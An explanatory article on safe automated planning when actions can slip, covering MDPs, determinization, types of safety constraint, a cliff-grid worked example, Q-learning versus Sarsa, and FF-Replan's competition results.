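# Safe planning when actions can slip: how ignoring noise in the planner's model leads to safety violations

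## Plans, noisy moves and safety constraints

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence and robotics concerned with choosing actions before taking them. A planner is a program that predicts where each action would lead and returns a course of action that reaches a goal efficiently. Safe planning also requires the agent (the robot or vehicle that carries out the actions) to avoid unsafe situations, such as a collision or a fall. Whether it does depends on how accurate the planner's predictions are. Wheels skid, gusts push aircraft sideways, and pilots respond late. If the planner's predictions leave out this noise, it can return a plan that meets every safety constraint in its model but violates one when the agent carries it out.

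### States, actions and the transition model

A robot moves across a floor of square cells. A *state* describes the situation in as much detail as planning needs, here the cell the robot occupies, and an *action* is a command such as "move east". That command usually moves the robot one cell east, but occasionally a wheel skids and the robot ends up in the cell north or south of where it started. This is a *slip*, an outcome in which an action leads to a state other than the intended one.

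The planner's *transition model* gives the probability, P(s′|s,a), that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. If the robot slips on one move in ten, equally often to either side, the model for "move east" assigns probability 0.9 to the cell to the east and 0.05 each to the cells to the north and south.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model for decisions with uncertain outcomes. It consists of states, actions, a transition model and a cost for each transition. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024) point out in their textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning* that this is a property of the model, not of the world, since a modeller can include the relevant history in the state. For example, if one skid makes another more likely, the modeller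 can add "skidded on the last move" to the state. The basic MDP also assumes that the agent can tell which state it has reached after each move.

The same paper calls the slipping grid, a classic test problem, often unrealistic, because a real robot breaks each move into smaller steps and uses feedback to correct its position. Many skids therefore never become whole-cell slips. The grid is good for arithmetic, but one has to measure how often a particular robot slips by a whole cell.

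A *deterministic planner* assumes that each action has one certain outcome, usually the intended or most likely one. In the example, it replaces 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 with "east, probability 1". This makes the search for a plan much easier. But the prediction no longer includes the cells to the north and south, so the planner never checks whether one of them is a stairwell, and its safety check can miss the danger even when it is correct about the intended cells.

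Vermaelen and Holvoet (2023) give a small example of this in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming*. Their robot has to cross the middle of a five-by-five grid whose outer ring of cells is unsafe. If every move lands as intended, two commands to move right are enough. But the first command can also land the robot one row too high or too low, which is still safe, and a second "move right" from there may carry it into the outer ring. The intended outcomes alone don't show that the same command is more dangerous there than in the middle row.

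### Plans, replanning and policies

A fixed plan is a sequence of actions, such as east, east, north. After a slip, the remaining commands start from the wrong cell. If each move has a 10% chance of slipping, a ten-move plan runs as written about 35% of the time.

One remedy is *replanning*, in which the agent notices that it is somewhere unexpected and makes a new plan from there. Another is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state. The agent repeatedly observes its state and takes the action the policy gives, so a slip needs no special treatment.

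The two can look alike from outside because both respond to slips, but they differ in how the agent chose the move before the slip. An agent that replans with a deterministic model picks each move as though it will succeed, which goes badly wrong when a slip leads to a *dead end*, a state from which the goal can no longer be reached. Ghallab and colleagues give the example of a slot machine whose three reels show a, b and c, where the goal is three b's or three c's. The agent can respin one reel at a time, each letter is equally likely, and once two reels match, only the third can still change. Respinning the left and right reels, in either order, gives three b's if both come up b, so a planner that assumes they will rates the two orders as equal. But if the agent respins the right reel first and it comes up a, the machine shows a-b-a. Only the middle reel can then change, so the agent cannot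 reach the goal even by replanning. Starting with the left reel never leads to a dead end.

A policy accounts for slips in advance only if it is computed from the full transition model. A policy computed from a deterministic model also gives an action for every cell, but each action is chosen as if slips did not exist.

*Value iteration* is the basic method for doing so. It assigns each state s a value V(s), the expected cost of getting from s to the goal. Goal states have value 0. The other values start from a guess, and the planner then updates them all, over and over, until they stop changing:

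Vₖ₊₁(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) · [cost(s,a,s′) + Vₖ(s′)]

For each action, the sum averages the cost of the step plus the estimated cost of continuing from the next state, weighting each possible next state by its probability. The minimum selects the action with the lowest average, and the policy takes that action in each state.

Suppose a move costs 1, the cell ahead has value 4, and the cells to either side have values 5 and 30, the last being a muddy hollow. Value iteration averages over the possible next cells and gets 1 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.05 × 30 = 6.35. A deterministic planner counts only the cell ahead and gets 1 + 4 = 5. Suppose there is also a second action whose possible next cells all have value 5, so both methods score it 6. The deterministic planner then chooses the move beside the hollow, while value iteration chooses the second action.

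### Three kinds of safety constraint

Value iteration on its own treats an unsafe state as an expensive one, so a large enough saving in travel can outweigh it. A safety constraint is a limit that no saving can buy off. It applies over a *horizon*, the number of steps over which one judges safety, and an *unsafe state* is any state that it forbids. (Textbooks on planning also use "safe" for a policy that is certain to reach its goal, which is a different matter: such a policy may drive straight through a forbidden cell on the way.)

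The strictest kind is a *worst-case constraint*, under which no outcome in the transition model may take the agent into an unsafe state, however improbable that outcome is. Vermaelen and Holvoet's planner uses this constraint. It considers only intended outcomes when it searches for a way to the goal, but every listed outcome when it checks safety. This constraint can be impossible to satisfy. On their five-by-five grid, many cells have no acceptable action, and the planner returns no policy unless the user excludes those cells from the robot's possible locations.

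A *joint chance constraint* requires the probability of at least one violation over the whole horizon to be at most Δ, the *risk bound*. "Joint" means that the limit covers all steps together, since risks that look negligible on each step add up over a long run.

An *expected-count constraint* limits an average instead: the expected number of steps that the agent spends in unsafe states must be at most Δ.

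The same behaviour can satisfy one of these and violate another. For example, suppose a robot has to cross a hall with two spills on the floor, where the cells under a spill are unsafe and Δ is 0.1. The shortest route takes 8 moves and passes a wide spill. On one of those moves the robot has a 0.05 chance of slipping into the spill, and if it does, it spends four steps in unsafe cells. A 10-move route passes a narrow spill with the same chance of slipping in, but the robot then spends only one step in an unsafe cell. A 16-move detour stays far enough from both spills that no slip can put the robot in an unsafe cell.

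| Route | Moves | Probability of any violation | Expected count | Worst-case | Joint chance, Δ = 0.1 | Expected count, Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the wide spill | 8 | 0.05 | 0.20 | fails | passes | fails |
| Past the narrow spill | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | fails | passes | passes |
| Detour | 16 | 0 | 0 | passes | passes | passes |

The shortest acceptable route differs under each constraint. A deterministic planner predicts no slips, so it finds no violations on any route and takes the 8-move one under every constraint. That route is the right choice under the joint chance constraint, but it violates the other two, and the planner cannot detect those violations.

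A policy that meets the worst-case constraint also meets the expected-count constraint, because its expected count is zero. A policy that keeps the expected count below Δ also keeps the probability of any violation below Δ. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) give a short proof of this second step in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The probability of at least one violation never exceeds the sum of the probabilities at each step (Boole's inequality), and that sum is the expected count. Keeping the probability below Δ does not guarantee an expected count below Δ, as the wide spill shows. The two quantities are equal when the first violation ends the run, as a crash would, because the count is then either 0 or 1.

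Planners often use the expected number of violations even when the real concern is the probability of any violation, because the expected number is mathematically convenient. It is a sum over steps, like travel cost, so the same methods can handle both. The probability of any violation is not such a sum, because a second violation in the same run adds nothing to it. Wachi and colleagues report that most work on joint chance constraints relies on approximations or extra assumptions for this reason.

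The substitution is conservative if early and late violations count equally. Many methods in reinforcement learning, where a program improves its policy by trial and error, instead discount the future, multiplying whatever happens at step t by γᵗ for some γ slightly below 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how this weakens the guarantee. By that formula, with γ = 0.99 and 101 time steps, a policy that meets a discounted limit meant to keep the risk below 5% is guaranteed only to keep it below about 8.6%. Tightening the limit can compensate, but it makes the policy more conservative.

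When a constraint limits an average, the best policy may also choose at random. Ghallab and colleagues show this for MDPs with limits on expected costs, and it happens in the hall too. A robot that randomly goes past the wide spill a third of the time, and past the narrow one otherwise, has an expected count of exactly 0.1. It averages 9.3 moves, fewer than if it always took the 10-move route. But a third of its runs use a route that would fail the constraint if the robot always took it.

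Runs can differ widely when the limit is above 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and a move to the right ends both. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right in every run. If only the *expected* damage has to stay within 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time, and roughly one run in three does more than 5 units of damage.

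### Random slips and unknown slip rates

All these calculations take the 0.05 as given, but in practice it is an estimate and may be wrong. The randomness of the slips is *aleatoric* uncertainty, and ignorance of their probabilities is *epistemic* uncertainty. As *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains, more data reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

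Suppose the robot makes 20 trial moves beside a spill and slips into it once. The obvious estimate of the slip rate is 0.05, which satisfies a joint chance constraint with Δ = 0.1. But a robot with a true rate of 0.15 would slip at most once in 20 moves about 18% of the time, so the trial hardly rules out a rate that breaks the constraint. A thousand more moves would settle the question, but they would not reduce the robot's chance of slipping.

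An ordinary MDP includes the slip probability but cannot represent uncertainty about it. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) set out to address this limitation in *Decision-making under uncertainty*. One answer is the *robust MDP*, which Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) survey in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. It replaces each probability with a set of candidates, such as every value that is plausible given the data, and the planner looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable candidate. Vermaelen and Holvoet argue that slips are too sporadic to estimate accurately, so their planner uses no probabilities and needs only a list of possible outcomes. They recommend an MDP when accurate probabilities are available.

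A deterministic planner sets the slip rate to zero even if engineers know it precisely, which is a more basic mistake than estimating the rate poorly.

Eight cases follow: a cliff path small enough to work through by hand, a planning competition, a rover on unknown ground, a warehouse robot, a Mars landing, aircraft collision warnings, robots on rough terrain, and planning with a transition model learned from data. Each shows either how ignoring noise leads to safety violations or how planners account for it.

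## A path beside a cliff, worked by hand

The smallest of the eight cases is a grid whose bottom row, row 0, is a cliff. Its cells are unsafe, and a robot that enters one falls, which ends the run. The robot starts in row 1, and the goal is 20 columns to the right in the same row. The robot can move right, up or down, and each move has a cost of 1. Moves up and down always succeed. A move right always advances the robot one column, but with probability 0.05 it also drops the robot one row, independently of earlier moves.

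### The edge and the detour

A deterministic planner replaces the 0.95 with 1 and compares two routes. The robot can make 20 moves right along row 1, at the edge of the cliff, or it can go up to row 2, make 20 moves right and come down again, which takes 22 moves. Neither route enters row 0 in the planner's model, so both pass the safety check, and the planner takes the shorter one.

In reality, every slip from row 1 sends the robot over the cliff. The robot reaches the goal only if all 20 moves go as intended, which has probability 0.95²⁰ = 0.36, so about 64 runs in 100 end in a fall.

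Yet the run that the planner predicted is still the most likely single history, meaning a complete record of what happens on each move. The edge route has 21 possible histories: the robot arrives, or it falls on one of the 20 moves. It arrives with probability 0.36. It falls on the first move with probability 0.05, and falling on any particular later move is less likely than that. The fall-free history is therefore about seven times as likely as the next most likely one, but the 20 histories that end in a fall have a total probability of 0.64. A planner that judges a route by its most likely history ignores that total. On a path 58 columns long, the fall-free history is still the most likely one, but its probability is only 0.051, and the robot falls in the other 95% of runs.

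Replanning cannot help on the edge, because the only possible deviation from the plan is a fall, which leaves nothing to plan. Replanning works much better when the agent can recover from its errors, as in many of the planning competition problems described in the next section.

A slip on row 2 only puts the robot in row 1, and if the robot steps back up before it moves right again, it can never fall. This policy goes up in row 1, right in row 2, and down once above the goal. The robot makes one move up at the start and 20 moves right. Each of the first 19 moves right has a 0.05 chance of a slip, which requires one extra move up, so these slips add 0.95 moves on average. The last move right ends above the goal with probability 0.95, and the robot then needs one move down. If it slips on that last move, it lands directly in the goal. The expected length is therefore 1 + 20 + 0.95 + 0.95 =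 22.9 moves.

No policy without risk averages fewer than 22.9 moves. The robot starts and ends in row 1, so its moves up must equal its moves down plus its slips. Twenty moves right produce one slip on average in any row, so the expected total is 21 plus twice the expected number of moves down. A policy without risk makes its last move right from row 2 or higher, and then needs at least one move down 95% of the time. Its expected total is therefore at least 21 + 2 × 0.95 = 22.9 moves.

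The robot does have to step back up after a slip, though. If it carries out "up, 20 times right, down" as a fixed plan, it falls whenever it slips twice, which happens in 26% of runs. Replanning with the deterministic model is no better. After the first slip the robot is in row 1, and the shortest route from there runs along the edge, so a second slip still sends it off the cliff. The policy removes the risk entirely and takes 2.9 more moves than the edge route would take without slips.

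### How small risks add up

The 0.36 is an instance of a general formula. Let p be the probability that a step ends in failure, given that none of the earlier steps did. The agent survives the first step with probability 1 − p, the first two with probability (1 − p)², and T steps with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. The probability of at least one failure in T steps is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

| Risk per step, p | T = 20 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 |
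|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64.2% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18.2% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

When p × T is small, the total risk is close to p × T, which is also the upper bound from Boole's inequality. When T reaches 1/p, the total risk is about 63%, or slightly more if p is large. The edge route has exactly T = 1/p, with 20 moves and a 1 in 20 risk on each.

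The formula also gives the largest risk per step that keeps the total risk over T steps within a bound Δ, which is 1 − (1 − Δ)^(1/T). With Δ = 0.1, this limit is 0.53% for 20 moves, about a tenth of this robot's slip rate, and 0.01% for 1,000 moves.

If p is constant and greater than zero, the probability of survival shrinks by the same factor on every step and tends to 0. It also tends to 0 if the risk varies but never drops below some fixed positive value. A robot that patrols the edge indefinitely will therefore fall. Better wheels can only delay the fall, which comes on average on move 20 if p is 5% and on move 1,000 if p is 0.1%. So no policy with a constant positive risk per step can meet a joint chance constraint with Δ below 1 over an unlimited horizon.

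A risk that shrinks over time may or may not avoid this. Suppose the risk is 1/2 on the first step, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third, and so on. The probability of surviving T steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … = 1/(T + 1), which still tends to 0. If the risks are instead the squares of those numbers (1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on), the probability is (T + 2)/(2T + 2), which never drops below one half. In general, as long as no single step is certain to fail, the agent has a positive chance of surviving forever exactly when the risks add up to a finite number. A robot that moves steadily further from the cliff might meet this condition, but it can't if it stays at the same distance, with the same positive risk on every move.

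### Giving the fall a cost

Many designers give each failure a penalty, C, instead of using a safety constraint, and let the planner minimise the expected total. The penalty has no effect on a deterministic planner, because its model contains no falls on the edge route. The planner multiplies C by zero and takes the edge whether C is 10 or 10 million.

A planner with the correct transition model takes C into account. On the edge route, the robot always makes the first move, makes the second with probability 0.95, the third with probability 0.95², and so on. The expected number of moves is 12.8, fewer than 20 because a fall ends the run early. The route's expected cost is therefore 12.8 + 0.64C. The detour costs 22.9 whatever C is. The robot also has an unintended third option, stepping down off the cliff on its first move, which costs 1 + C.

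| Cost of a fall, C | Edge | Detour | Stepping off at once | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.2 | 22.9 | 11 | Stepping off |
| 20 | 25.7 | 22.9 | 21 | Stepping off |
| 30 | 32.1 | 22.9 | 31 | Detour |
| 100 | 77.0 | 22.9 | 101 | Detour |

The edge never has the lowest cost of the three, because it beats the detour only if C is below 15.7 and beats stepping off only if C is above 33. Stepping off has the lowest cost whenever C is below 21.9. With C = 20, a planner with a perfectly accurate model sends the robot over the cliff immediately. This is the correct choice under the costs it was given, since stepping off costs 21 and the detour costs 22.9.

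Value iteration can also mix these plans, because it picks the best action separately in each state. This slightly lowers the threshold for taking the detour, to C = 21.8, but some risk remains above it. Suppose the robot is on the detour and slips into row 1 with one column to go. Going up, right and usually down again takes 2.95 moves on average, while going straight to the goal has an expected cost of 1 + 0.05C, which is lower when C is below 39. So with C = 30, the robot takes the detour but still falls in 0.25% of runs. The optimal policy avoids all risk of a fall only when C is above 39.

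A value of C that works on one grid can also fail on another. If the goal were 40 columns away instead of 20, the detour would cost 43.9, and with C = 30 the planner would again step off the cliff. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same problem in programs that learn to drive, where a hand-set collision penalty is often hard to interpret because its effect depends heavily on the size of the other rewards and penalties.

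Published work contains failure costs that are too low in this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the reward functions that researchers had used to train driving programs (a reward is a cost with the sign reversed). Of the ten papers it studied closely, nine gave enough detail to compare the scores of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashes a higher score.

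The remaining two passed that test but failed a finer one. For each reward function, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice, then compared that rate with estimates for American drivers. Even the strictest of the nine would have rated driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Real-world standards apply to all but one of the nine, which came from a racing video game.

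The same kind of calculation applies on the grid. If a shortcut saves 2.9 moves, the planner will take it when the risk of a fall is below roughly 2.9/C. Even when a fall is penalized 100 times as heavily as a move (C = 100), the planner will accept a risk of up to about 2.9%. To keep it from accepting more than 0.1%, C would have to be about 2,900.

If C is very high, a program that learns by trial and error may never learn to drive well. Knox and colleagues explain that the program drives badly early in training, so with a severe penalty it may correctly learn that not driving is better, and then never improve. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training. In practice, designers tend to adjust the numbers until the behaviour looks right. All eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error.

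A planner with a known model doesn't have this problem, and on the grid any C above 39 works. But this depends on the detour being risk-free. Where every route carries some risk, someone has to decide how much is acceptable. In the Mars landing case, the planner takes that limit as an explicit risk bound instead of a penalty.

### Q-learning and Sarsa on the cliff

A well-known reinforcement learning experiment from the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a similar cliff. Researchers still use the task as a test. *QnRL* (2026), for example, trains on it and describes a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start and the goal in the two bottom corners and ten cells of cliff between them. Each move earns a reward of −1. Stepping into the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The episode ends only when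 the agent reaches the goal, so it gains nothing by jumping. The shortest path goes up one row, along the edge and down to the goal, and its 13 moves give a total reward, or *return*, of −13.

In this experiment every move lands where intended, and the noise comes from the agent's own exploration. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions that look inferior, since its estimates may be wrong. Under the *ε-greedy* rule, it picks a random direction with probability ε and the best-rated one otherwise. Sutton and Barto set ε to 0.1.

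They compared two learning methods. Both keep a number Q(s,a) for each state and action, an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. After each move, both adjust that number part of the way towards a target, which is the reward r just received plus an estimate of what follows from the next state s′:

Q-learning: r + maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

Sarsa: r + Q(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

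Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, updates its estimates as if the agent were certain to take the best action in the next state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces Sarsa to a 1994 paper by Rummery and Niranjan. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, which is sometimes random. Over many visits, random steps into the cliff therefore lower Sarsa's estimates for the cells beside it. In Q-learning, they lower only the estimate for moving down from those cells, which doesn't affect the maximum used in updates.

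Sutton and Barto ran both for 500 episodes. Q-learning learned the path along the edge, and the agent kept falling off because of its random moves. Sarsa learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Once learning settled, Sarsa's return was around −25 per episode and Q-learning's was around −50, although Q-learning had found the better path for an agent that never explores.

The compounding formula accounts for most of Q-learning's loss. One of the four random choices points towards the cliff, so with ε = 0.1 the agent steps off with probability 0.025 on each move that starts beside the cliff. The shortest path has 11 such moves, so about a quarter of attempts end in a fall (1 − 0.975¹¹ ≈ 0.24). Each fall carries a penalty of 100 and sends the agent back to the start.

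A variant called *Expected Sarsa* averages Q over all possible next actions, weighting each by the probability that the agent takes it, instead of waiting to see which action comes next. Value iteration averages over slips in the same way when planning. Suppose the agent is in a cell on the edge, five moves from the goal, and has learned the correct values for a robot that never explores. Then "right" is worth −5, "up" and "left" are worth −7, and "down" is worth −113, because the robot falls and then needs 13 moves from the start. Q-learning values the cell at −5. Expected Sarsa, with weights of 0.925 for "right" and 0.025 for each of the others, values it at −7.8. This difference is large for a single cell, and it accumulates along the edge.

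Van Seijen and colleagues (2009), whose results Sutton and Barto reprint, tested all three methods on this task over as many as 100,000 episodes. Expected Sarsa had the highest average return at every learning rate they tried. They also observed that Q-learning first finds paths that keep some distance from the cliff, then gradually shortens them until they run along the edge. The agent's actual returns fall as this happens, even though the path is improving according to Q-learning's estimates.

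*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) repeats the comparison with an exploration rate of ε = 0.3 and finds the same two paths. It also reports that performance drops as ε rises because the agent falls more often. The contrast between the paths was less reliable at lower learning rates, so the simulations used the highest possible one.

Like the deterministic planner, Q-learning on the cliff values a move as if all later moves will be free of noise. For Q-learning this can be reasonable, because exploration is usually temporary. If the agent trains in a simulator and stops exploring before anyone relies on it, the edge is the best path and Sarsa's detour wastes moves. Sutton and Barto note that if ε gradually falls to zero, both methods end up with the optimal path. The edge may not be the best path for an agent that learns while it works. Poole and Mackworth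 (2023), in *On-Policy Learning*, give the example of a robot near the top of a flight of stairs, where even an optimal route may be dangerous while the robot is still exploring.

The slips in the 20-column grid never stop, so the edge is never the right path there. Q-learning would learn this given enough experience. Its targets use the states the agent actually reaches, so repeated slips into the cliff would lower its estimate for moving right along the edge. Q-learning ignores noise in the agent's choice of action, but it accounts for noise in the action's effect. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a version of the task with this second kind of noise. In its "windy cliffs", every step has a one-in-three chance of going in a random direction, even after training ends.

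## A planner that ignored probabilities and won a competition

Replanning was useless at the edge of the cliff, but in many other tasks a slip only causes a delay. FF-Replan was a program that planned as if actions never slipped and made a new plan whenever one did. It won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004, where most of its rivals solved MDPs.

The result surprised even the program's developers. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) gave the first technical description of the program in *FF-Replan*. They called it a strawman with obvious shortcomings and hoped other researchers would soon surpass it. They also ran a later version on the problems from the 2006 competition, which it had not entered, and it outperformed every entrant.

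### The algorithm

FF-Replan gets its plans from FF, a fast deterministic planner that Hoffmann and Nebel published in 2001. It works in four steps:

1. Convert the transition model into a deterministic one. This step is called *determinization*.
2. Use FF to find a sequence of actions from the current state to the goal.
3. Follow the plan through the deterministic model, and store each predicted state in a table with the action planned for it.
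4. Carry out the action for the current state and observe where it leads. If the new state is in the table, take the action stored there. If not, go back to step 2.

Yoon and colleagues tried two kinds of determinization. *Most-likely-outcome determinization* keeps only the most probable outcome of each action. The version that won in 2004 used this method.

*All-outcomes determinization* turns each possible outcome of an action into a separate action with a certain result. For a robot that sometimes slips north or south, "move east" becomes three actions, one that always leads east, one north and one south. If the plan includes any of the three, the robot carries out the ordinary "move east", and the plan stays on course only if the chosen outcome occurs. The method ignores probabilities, so the planner can choose an outcome with a probability of 0.01 as freely as one with a probability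 of 0.99.

The all-outcomes version selects an action only if some sequence of outcomes, however improbable, leads from that action to the goal. This check is useful because it makes the planner stop when it reaches a dead end, but the planner can still enter one.

### Results in 2004 and 2006

A competition server simulated each problem. The planner sent an action, and the server drew an outcome at random and returned the new state. Each planner had up to 30 trials per problem, and in 2004 it had 15 minutes to complete them all. The organisers compared planners by the fraction of trials that reached the goal and the average number of actions in those trials.

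Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the 2004 problems too. For most of those problems, the table shows how many trials reached the goal.

| 2004 problems | Dead ends | Most-likely-outcome version | All-outcomes version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (9 problems) | No | 210 of 270 | 270 of 270 |
| Boxworld (5 problems) | No | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| Air travel | No | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
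| Tyre problem with roadside assistance | No | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Tyre problem without assistance | Yes | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Exploding blocks | Yes | 3 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi variant | Yes | 0 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

In Blocksworld, the planner builds a tower and sometimes drops a block on the table. In Boxworld, it delivers boxes between cities, and a truck occasionally ends up in the wrong one. Replanning suits both domains because these errors are easy to correct and the intended outcome is always the most likely one. The all-outcomes version succeeded in every trial of all 14 problems. No rival without human-written guidance or machine learning did so on more than five. The most-likely-outcome version failed on two Blocksworld problems, apparently because FF took too long to find plans.

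The two tyre problems show how much dead ends matter. In each, a car drives between towns and sometimes gets a flat tyre. In one problem, the driver can phone for help at 100 times the cost of a move, and both versions of the planner always reach the goal. In the other, there is no phone, so a flat tyre in a town with no spare is a dead end, and both versions fail in 23 of 30 trials.

The organisers' account of the competition, which TU Dortmund hosts, includes a calculation that matches this result. The shortest route has nine moves, each with a 0.85 chance of avoiding a flat, so a planner that takes it succeeds with probability 0.85⁹ = 0.23, or about 7 times in 30. The best strategy succeeds with probability 0.57, or about 17 times in 30. One planner that used the full transition model, mGPT, succeeded 16 times. (The results also list an entrant with 30 successes, which is hard to reconcile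 with the 0.57.)

In exploding blocks, FF-Replan usually failed, but every other entrant failed in all 30 trials. Having the right probabilities did not help planners that could not solve the problem in time.

The 2006 competition had nine domains with 15 problems each. Averaged over the domains, the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan reached the goal in 77% of trials, compared with 54% for the official winner, FPG. FF-Replan also had the highest success rate in three of the five domains with dead ends. Yoon and colleagues think it did well mainly because it handled large problems better than its rivals. They also found that the exploding-blocks problems were much easier than in 2004, and that many of the tyre problems could be solved without choosing the route carefully. Where the route did matter, FF-Replan seems to have been lucky not to get more flat tyres. They suggested that future organisers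 use a replanner to help design some problems, to make sure that replanning would do badly on them.

A planner can come first in such a ranking and still have a poor safety record. One domain in the 2006 competition was a toy model of road driving in which a move can kill the driver. FF-Replan came first in that domain by reaching the goal in 71% of trials. The success rate counts fatal crashes and timeouts alike as failures, so it does not show how many of the other 29% of trials ended in death.

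### Why both versions miss dead ends

In exploding blocks, a block may detonate when the planner puts it down, destroying whatever is underneath. Once detonated, it is harmless. The best strategy is therefore to detonate each block before building the tower, by repeatedly putting it down on a block that the tower does not need.

The most-likely-outcome version never does this because no block explodes in its model. The extra moves would only make the plan longer.

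The same kind of determinization can also make the goal unreachable in the planner's model. In the air travel problem, every journey ends with an action that usually fails and that the planner has to repeat until it works. The action's most likely outcome is that nothing happens, so in the deterministic model no journey ever ends. FF finds no plan, which is why this version failed in all 30 trials.

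The all-outcomes version models the explosion as an option the planner can choose. Given "put the block down safely" and "put the block down and blow up the tower", the planner chooses the safe one. But when the robot carries out the action, the explosion happens as often as before.

This optimism can turn errors into shortcuts. Yoon and colleagues point out that moving a block to the table normally takes two actions, but a failed attempt to pick it up leaves it there after one. The all-outcomes version can therefore plan to drop the block. They suspect that such shortcuts help FF find plans faster, but each of these plans works only if the mistake happens at the right moment.

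### When replanning loses

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, set out conditions under which a planner that determinizes the problem does worse than one that uses the probabilities. They called such problems "probabilistically interesting". A blog post, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, summarises the conditions as follows:

- There is more than one route to the goal.
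- Where the routes diverge, the agent's choice of action affects which one it follows. If luck alone decides, a better planner has no advantage.
- There is a dead end that the agent can avoid, or at least make less likely, by choosing between actions that could each still lead to the goal.

The last condition rules out Blocksworld, which has no dead ends. It also rules out problems where every action carries the same risk, and problems where the risky action can never lead to the goal, since even a deterministic planner would reject that action.

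Thiébaux and Little (2008) wrote a problem for a later competition that meets all three conditions with very few actions. A person is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. They can call for help, and someone will certainly put the ladder back, or they can climb down without it, with a 0.4 probability of a fatal fall. Climbing down without the ladder takes one action, while calling for help and then using the ladder takes two. Both versions of FF-Replan choose to climb down without the ladder.

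Little and Thiébaux also considered a determinization that restores the probabilities as costs. Each outcome is still a separate action, but an outcome with probability p costs −log p. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the lowest-cost plan is the most probable single sequence of outcomes that reaches the goal. This gives the right answer on the roof, because calling for help costs nothing and surviving the climb costs −log 0.6, or about 0.51. (The warehouse case also corrects the costs of a deterministic map.) The method still fails on other problems.

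One such problem is a small *triangle tyre-world*, a simplified version of a test domain from the same paper. A car has to drive from A to C on one-way roads. The direct road passes through one town, X, which has no spare tyre. The other route follows the remaining two sides of the triangle through P, B and Q, which all have spares. On each move, the car has a 0.2 chance of arriving with a flat tyre. A car with a flat can't leave a town until the driver changes the tyre, which takes one action. A flat on arrival at C does not matter.

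The direct road takes two moves, but the car gets stuck at X with probability 0.2. The detour never leads to a dead end. It takes four moves and an average of 0.6 tyre changes, or 4.6 actions on average.

Both versions of FF-Replan take the direct road because it needs two moves and the detour needs four. If the car gets a flat at X, neither can find a new plan. Adding the −log p costs does not help. The most probable sequence on each road has no flats, and its probability is 0.8² = 0.64 on the direct road and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 on the detour, so the direct road still looks better. But the detour reaches the goal with probability 1, because all 16 of its possible sequences end there. The most likely history was also a poor guide to the total risk in the cliff example.

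The direct road gets much riskier as the triangle grows. It has n moves, while the detour has 2n. On the direct road, the car has to pass through n − 1 towns without a flat, so the compounding formula from the cliff example gives a success probability of 0.8ⁿ⁻¹.

| Moves on the direct road | Probability of reaching C directly | Average actions on the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 51% | 9.4 |
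| 8 | 21% | 19.0 |
| 16 | 3.5% | 38.2 |

Little and Thiébaux's conditions concern the chance of reaching the goal, not the number of actions it takes. Even without dead ends, replanning can take more actions than necessary. In the 2006 Blocksworld problems, FF-Replan averaged 73 actions in its successful trials, while another entrant, FOALP, solved every trial with an average of 37.

The conditions do not cover safety directly either. A robot that slips into a spill can drive out again, so the spill is not a dead end, and a replanner may reach the goal every time but regularly violate the safety constraint. The conditions apply to safety only if each unsafe state is treated as a dead end, as the cliff grid did by ending the run.

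### The case for ignoring noise

The best argument for determinization is speed. A problem described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million possible states, and one with 40 has about a trillion. An optimal policy may need to specify an action for a large share of those states, while a deterministic planner only needs to find one path to the goal. On the Boxworld problem with the most cities, the all-outcomes version took less than a second per trial and always succeeded. A planner that solved the MDP using human-written guidance reached the goal in 14 of 30 trials and took about a minute for each success.

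Determinization also loses little when errors are easy to correct. If recovering from a dropped block takes only one or two extra actions, a planner gains little by preparing for the drop, and the preparation may take more time than it saves.

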